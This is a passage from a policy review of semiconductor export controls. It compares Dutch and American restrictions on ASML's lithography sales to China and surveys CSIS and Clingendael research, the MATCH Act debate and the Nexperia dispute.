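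| Particular purposes (end uses) | Includes making advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses and cyber surveillance |
| Services | Includes helping to make advanced chips in China | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |

The Netherlands has no end-user controls, and it doesn't apply its controls on end uses and services to chipmaking. This difference from the American rules matters most for goods that aren't on a control list. An American company needs a licence to sell even an ordinary etching machine to a SMIC factory if the factory makes advanced chips. ASML can sell the same factory a dry DUV machine without a licence, unless the weapons or military rules apply.

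The gap is narrower for listed goods, because Dutch officials consider the buyer and the intended use when they judge an application. The Select Committee reports that the Netherlands restricts some ASML tools for particular customers. Allen and Goldston mention an allegation that the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to service machines in China and supply spare parts for them.

The committee tried to measure the gap between American and allied controls in sales. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million of equipment to Chinese companies that were on a US restricted list at the time, while ASML sold them $2.98 billion. Between 2022 and 2024 the American total fell by 56 per cent, and the combined total for ASML and Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker, more than tripled. These sales were not necessarily illegal or even subject to a licence. American toolmakers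 also don't compete with ASML in lithography.

The difference almost disappears if one counts every company listed by February 2025, including those added after the sale. On that measure, two of the American toolmakers made 20 per cent of their 2024 revenue from listed companies, and ASML and Tokyo Electron made 19 per cent. American firms had been selling to Chinese companies that Washington had not yet listed. This supports the committee's case for controls on the whole of China, but weakens the claim that allied firms are the main problem. American officials also approved many sales to companies they had listed. One toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates between 2021 and 2024, and received 110.

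### Authority, capacity and will

Allen and Goldston say an effective control requires authority (the legal power to act), capacity (the staff and money to enforce the rules) and will. They argue that allies already have most of the authority they need. Some allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they imposed restrictions under existing laws they had previously thought insufficient.

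The delay in 2023 is their main example of the harm weak will can do. The controls announced in March took effect only in July in Japan and in September in the Netherlands. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a *Financial Times* analysis of customs data, and most came from the Netherlands and Japan. Two months of customs data are not enough to distinguish stockpiling from normal expansion, but the timing is consistent with stockpiling.

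Allen and Goldston made five recommendations:

- Allies should stop their citizens and companies from helping China to make advanced chips. They could do this by treating such work as support for weapons of mass destruction, much as Allen and Benson had suggested in 2023.
- They should adopt controls specific to China, since front companies can get around controls on military buyers alone.
- They should create their own versions of the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR).
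- Penalties should be large enough to deter. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries paid a fine worth about 3 per cent of the shipments involved.
- The United States and its allies should spend more on licensing and enforcement.

China-specific controls would depart sharply from the Netherlands' country-neutral approach, which reduces the risk of Chinese retaliation. A Dutch foreign direct product rule (FDPR) would go further. If it copied the American rule closely, the Dutch government could claim authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan on ASML's machines.

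### Whether to compel the allies

The Select Committee wants Washington to apply the FDPR to allied equipment if persuasion fails, and the MATCH Act would require it to do so. Other CSIS researchers are more cautious. *Balancing the Ledger*, by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, describes large gaps in allied controls but warns against "unrestrained unilateral action" and calls for close consultation with allies. Extraterritorial rules also encourage customers to avoid American suppliers, as CSET had warned. Allen's sources said Chinese buyers were demanding equipment supply chains with no American citizens in them.

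Benson and Linafelter raised several doubts about the MATCH Act in 2026. They were wrong to say that the Dutch and Japanese governments cannot go beyond the Wassenaar list on their own, since both did so in 2023. Their practical objections are stronger. The Commerce Department has lost many of the experts who negotiated earlier agreements, and China could retaliate against the Netherlands by withholding materials that Dutch manufacturers need. The bill could also worsen a global shortage of memory chips, because CXMT and YMTC rely heavily on ASML's equipment. Memory prices already rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

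Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* supports the MATCH Act. During the Cold War, the United States and 16 allies coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a voluntary committee, while the United States threatened, under a 1951 law, to cut off aid to countries that did not follow the controls. The MATCH Act would create a similar threat, and a companion bill, the STRIDE Act, would require the State Department to work with allies on common controls. But the precedent is imperfect, because the Netherlands no longer depends on American aid as it did after the Second World War.

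Just Security also argues that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer have to compete with Chinese firms for ASML's DUV machines. This partly answers the worry about memory chips. ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity for immersion machines by 30 per cent in 2027, and could sell other memory makers the machines it now sells to CXMT. Those sales would not help much if a ban on servicing slowed the machines CXMT already has, because new factories elsewhere take years to build.

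Chinese rules from April 2026 allow the government to forbid companies in China from complying with foreign extraterritorial controls. ASML could then break Chinese law by obeying American law. Just Security argues that if the Netherlands adopted matching controls itself, the FDPR would not apply and the conflict would disappear. That would remove one legal ground for retaliation, but China could still restrict exports of critical minerals.

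Benson and Linafelter also fear that further restrictions would help China's own toolmakers advance faster and leave the United States with less leverage. Allen had argued against this view in 2024, saying that if the United States began selling China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep building its own. Allen thought China would do the same with chipmaking equipment, and that half-measures had most of the drawbacks of strict controls but few of the benefits.

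ASML's finance chief sides with Benson and Linafelter on the MATCH Act. He repeated that warning in October 2026. The same day, Fouquet said that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin (财新网). The two statements are compatible if Chinese chipmakers have little reason to use inferior local machines while they can still buy ASML's. Both men have a commercial interest in the argument, but it identifies a weakness in Allen's analogy. China's government may be equally determined whatever the United States does, but Chinese chipmakers also have to choose whose machines to buy.

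## Clingendael: Dutch interests between Washington and Beijing

CSET and CSIS mostly study how the United States can get its allies to restrict more exports, while researchers at the Clingendael Institute ask what the Netherlands and the EU would gain or lose by agreeing. They have published little on lithography itself, and their main reports contain no equivalent of Khan's cost estimates or Allen's sales figures. They discuss ASML mainly as an example in work on quantum technology, Dutch companies and relations with China.

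### The 2019 position and what became of it

In August 2019, shortly after the government let ASML's EUV licence lapse, Brigitte Dekker and Maaike Okano-Heijmans published a Clingendael report calling for EU action on export control. They argued that the Netherlands and the EU shared some American concerns about China but did not want to use export controls to curb its technological rise. Officials who only want to keep Dutch lithography machines out of weapons programmes can approve a sale to a factory that makes chips for washing machines, but they have a reason to refuse it if the aim is to hold back China's chip industry.

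By 2023 Dutch policy had partly crossed that line. *Balancing openness, economic security and national security* (Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and Dekker, 2024) quotes three aims from the letter that announced the immersion DUV controls to parliament: keeping Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, avoiding long-term strategic dependencies, and preserving the country's technological lead. The first is the traditional purpose of export control, but the third is hard to separate from holding back a rival. The report accepts that governments, including the Dutch government, now use export controls to slow China's development. It suggests discussing these economic controls separately from controls on weapons, on which governments largely agree.

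That separation would be legally awkward for the Netherlands, because protecting an industry's lead is not a ground for controls under Article 9. The letter avoided the problem by presenting all three aims as matters of national security.

### Which security interest?

Frans-Paul van der Putten, a former coordinator of Clingendael's China Centre, thought the government had explained the controls badly. In *ASML, China, and Dutch national security interests*, which he wrote as an independent researcher, van der Putten (2023) inferred three possible reasons for them. China might use advanced chips against the Netherlands, for example in cyberattacks. Its armed forces might threaten stability around Taiwan. Or the Dutch might be supporting the United States because Europe relies on American power against Russia.

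Van der Putten doubted that the controls would stop China's military build-up, or that backing American policy in Asia would necessarily help keep the peace in Europe. The article also pointed out that the minister spoke of "national security" while the official gazette referred to "public security", and suggested that the gazette meant the interests of the general public. A simpler explanation is that Article 9 requires "public security" as the ground. But the main complaint is sound, because officials who judge applications case by case need to know which harm they are trying to prevent, and parliament needs to know it to assess their decisions.

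Van der Putten had earlier written about the October 2022 American rules with Sanne van der Lugt in the *Clingendael Spectator*, the institute's magazine, which is separate from its research reports. *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* argued that matching the rules would cost European firms more than American ones. ASML had sold €5.4 billion of DUV machines in 2020, including almost €4 billion of advanced models, and used the revenue to develop its next generation of machines. The article added that the rules targeted lithography and deposition, where European firms are strong, and spared etching, where American firms lead. That was only partly right, because the American end-use rules also cover etching machines. ASML's record sales in 2026 also suggest that it can finance its research with fewer Chinese orders, at least during a boom.

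### Lessons for quantum technology

The 2024 report is about whether to control exports of quantum computers, sensors and communication systems. Quantum Delta NL, the Dutch quantum programme, paid for it and has an interest in avoiding premature controls. The researchers interviewed experts and held two workshops in late 2023. They assumed that competition with China would continue until 2030 and built four scenarios by varying two other conditions.

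| | The United States acts alone | The United States cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **The Netherlands acts alone** | Washington presses one country at a time, and the Dutch have little bargaining power | Washington considers Dutch interests, but the resulting deals may harm firms in other member states |
| **EU states coordinate** | They respond to American pressure as a bloc | Both sides give equal weight to the costs for American and European industry |

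Okano-Heijmans and colleagues preferred the last scenario but admitted that many consider it utopian. They hoped for somewhat more cooperation on both sides but expected Washington to keep dealing with member states individually. The MATCH Act fits that expectation, since American officials would judge each ally's controls separately.

To decide whether to control a technology, the report recommends weighing three tensions:

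- Security and technological leadership may require restrictions, but open trade helped to create that leadership.
- Universities and companies need to protect sensitive research while competing for foreign talent.
- Customs officers can inspect a machine at the border, but software and knowledge cross it unseen.

How open governments should be depends on the technology and how mature it is. They should be open about basic research and more cautious about military or commercial applications. If they impose controls too early, they can stop an industry from forming and end up knowing less about what their rivals are doing.

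Lithography was an easier case for export controls because it had a mature market, known suppliers and an obvious chokepoint. In quantum technology nobody knows yet where the chokepoints will be, so the report warns against simply copying the chip controls. However, its method has no thresholds or weights, so two officials could apply it to the same machine and reach opposite decisions. Waiting until a chokepoint is visible is also risky, because China may no longer need the product by then. The report notes that China already matches or leads the United States in quantum communication.

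The lithography case also showed that holding a chokepoint attracts pressure. The Dutch government first negotiated with Washington alone and was reluctant to give the European Commission even a coordinating role. It changed its mind, most clearly from late 2022, as it came to see a European approach as protection against pressure from both Washington and Beijing.

### Economic security and de-risking

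Clingendael's later work uses three terms from European policy. "Economic security" means protection against supply disruptions, economic coercion and the loss of sensitive technology. "De-risking" means reducing those risks while continuing to trade, whereas "decoupling" would end economic ties. "Strategic autonomy" is the ability to act without depending on another power. The Dutch government prefers "open strategic autonomy" to make clear that it does not want to close the economy.

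Clingendael's *Technological de-risking in Netherlands-China Relations* (2024) describes a shift in Dutch policy since the late 2010s from economic efficiency to economic security. The official motto since 2019 has been "open where possible, protect where necessary". The article proposes "protect where necessary and invest in technological leadership" as a more accurate version. The investment includes Project Beethoven, a €2.5 billion programme for the chip industry around Eindhoven, near ASML's headquarters. The article says there is little doubt that China is the main reason for measures that officials call country-neutral. The chapter on the Netherlands in Clingendael's *National Perspectives on Europe's De-risking from China* calls the country's approach "extensive but fragmented".

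*Government and businesses* (Korteweg, Okano-Heijmans and van Wijk, 2024), a brief commissioned by the foreign ministry, draws on interviews with ten companies and business organisations. They worried about the American response to China at least as much as about China itself, and warned against choosing sides. They wanted a joint European answer but disagreed about whether it should come from the Commission or from smaller groups of states. The sample is small, and companies with Chinese customers have an obvious reason to avoid taking sides. The brief recommended a long-term economic security strategy that would survive changes of government.

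A larger survey suggests that such a strategy would also need better publicity. Clingendael's *How Dutch companies deal with economic security* (2025) reports on 90 companies in sensitive or vital sectors. About nine in ten saw risks to their business, but only a third knew of the government's tools for dealing with them. The paper also describes nearly half as largely unfamiliar with the concept of economic security, but that figure seems to include the 27 per cent who gave a neutral answer, since only 19 per cent called themselves unfamiliar or very unfamiliar.

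### Dependence on both powers

Donald Trump's return to office made dependence on the United States a larger part of the argument. In the Dutch chapter of the European Think Tank Network on China's *Quest for Strategic Autonomy?* (2025), Clingendael's Xiaoxue Martin, Tobias Koster and Raoul Bunskoek describe ASML as an example of the "strategic squeeze" on a small trading country. In 2024 chipmaking machines made up almost a quarter of Dutch exports to the United States and were also a leading part of the €23.8 billion in goods the Netherlands sold to China. Meanwhile, Dutch politicians were growing uneasy about American cloud services, and the government was preparing in case American military support weakened.

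The European Think Tank Network on China summary concludes that the Netherlands should strengthen its policy by working with other countries, particularly within the EU, as it tries to reduce critical dependencies on the United States and China. It gives a long-term direction for policy but no guidance on which machines ASML should be allowed to sell in the meantime.

### ASML and Nexperia

A dispute over Nexperia, another Dutch chip company, soon showed how much damage a badly prepared intervention could do. Nexperia makes basic chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Chinese investors bought a majority stake in 2016 without much controversy. In September 2025 the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of the company under a Cold War law never used before, citing mismanagement and the transfer of technology to China. A court removed its Chinese chief executive, and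 in October China restricted exports of Nexperia chips made there. Carmakers in Europe, the United States and Japan ran into shortages. In November China agreed to ease the restrictions as part of a trade deal with the United States, and the Dutch minister suspended the order. A year later the dispute was still in the Dutch courts, according to a headline in Bits&Chips.

Clingendael's chapter on the Netherlands in *Fragmented Europe* (2026), a report by the European Think Tank Network on China, compares the two cases. It credits the foreign ministry with avoiding strong Chinese retaliation over ASML through regular talks, openness and high-level visits. Karremans, by contrast, did not inform the Chinese government beforehand and thought a far-reaching response unlikely. The chapter recommends that ministries share their knowledge of China and coordinate more closely, including with other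 EU states.

Diplomacy probably explains only part of the difference. China could cut off Nexperia chips that European factories needed immediately, but it still wanted to buy ASML's machines and so had a reason to avoid provoking further restrictions. The paper recognises that motive too. If that motive has been the main restraint on China, a countrywide ban would weaken it, because China would have fewer future purchases to protect.

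The chapter also says that court documents contradicted China's claim that Washington was behind the Nexperia intervention. The timeline in the European Think Tank Network on China (2026) report makes this less clear. In early 2025 American officials told the Dutch foreign ministry that they would extend export controls to Nexperia unless its chief executive left. They extended the controls in September, the same month Karremans acted. But the economic affairs ministry had been discussing mismanagement with the company since 2023, so it also had its own reasons to intervene.

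### Can the EU share the decision?

Okano-Heijmans and colleagues propose that countries with advanced firms in a field form a "coalition of technology holders", agree on controls and then seek wider adoption, rather than wait for all 27 member states to agree. Article 10 of the Dual-Use Regulation helps by letting a member state require a licence for goods that another has put under national control through Article 9, once the Commission has published that control. The Netherlands has encouraged others to follow its chip controls in this way, and Spain has done the same for quantum technology. The EU's decision in November 2025 to add chipmaking equipment to its common list is roughly the wider adoption that Okano-Heijmans and colleagues proposed as a second step.

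Under a common list, the Dutch minister still decides on ASML's applications, so Washington and Beijing know whom to press. Moving the decision to Brussels would change that, but according to the 2024 report, an EU mandate is highly unlikely. The Dutch government doesn't want one either. It would like other European countries to share the pressure, and in its 2024 response to a Commission white paper it supported closer coordination, but it insisted that export control remain national.

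Other member states have limited reason to accept that bargain. ASML would lose the sales, and countries closer to Russia depend more heavily on American protection. According to the Polish chapter of the 2025 European Think Tank Network on China report, Poland faces no dilemma between the United States and China on key security issues. Poland supports strategic autonomy, but understands it as economic diversification with close military cooperation with Washington. The United States can also treat member states differently. A January 2025 American rule on AI chips, since withdrawn, restricted Poland but not the Netherlands, Germany or France.

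Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* similarly finds that the EU plays a minor role in such negotiations. Bocconi University's Institute for European Policymaking's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* reports that the American government brought its support for Ukraine into the talks on DUV machines. If that is right, the pressure extended well beyond trade, and a better European licensing procedure would not have protected the Dutch. Clingendael's 2024 report likewise argues that member states can resist American pressure more easily if they depend less on American defence.

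A smaller coalition is more realistic for lithography. Germany has a direct stake through Zeiss, ASML's optics supplier, and already opposes the MATCH Act alongside the Netherlands and France. The Nexperia case gives the other countries a further reason to want a say, since the Dutch government's decision harmed carmakers outside the Netherlands.

### The case for stricter Dutch controls

Critics argue that Dutch caution has mostly helped China. AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese chipmakers are upgrading old ASML machines to make 7 nm chips. It argues that continued sales and servicing undermine the Netherlands' own security. Like Allen and Goldston, Sander Tordoir thought that Chinese buyers were stocking up before the controls took effect (quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring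 Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*).

The commercial cost of acting earlier might have been modest. CNAS's *Export Controls Give ASML and the Netherlands an Opportunity to Lead* (2022) argued that ASML could keep most of its Chinese sales if the Dutch adopted the American rules. Those sales did hold up, although partly because of the gap in the first Dutch rule.

Some sales of less advanced equipment also raise security questions. In February 2024 ASML delivered a DUV machine to a Shenzhen institute that works on quantum sensing, which could help detect submarines, according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. Clingendael's Rem Korteweg told the Dutch news programme *Nieuwsuur* that this was undoubtedly sensitive technology. If the machine was an older or dry model, it probably needed no Dutch licence at the time.

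The argument against simply adopting American rules is that a country that does so gives up its own judgement. Okano-Heijmans and colleagues warn that without more staff and expertise in export control, the EU may only ever react to American initiatives. The Dutch government has raised a related objection to the MATCH Act's reach.

The value of that judgement depends on how often Dutch officials would decide differently from American ones. In 2024 they regained control over two older immersion models only by requiring licences themselves. The MATCH Act's policy of refusal would leave them less room to decide. This would change little for the newest immersion machines, which the Dutch already seem to withhold from Chinese customers, but it would matter much more for older machines and for servicing, where critics say Dutch policy does the most harm. To defend its discretion there, the government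 would have to answer van der Putten's question about which Chinese chips endanger Dutch security.
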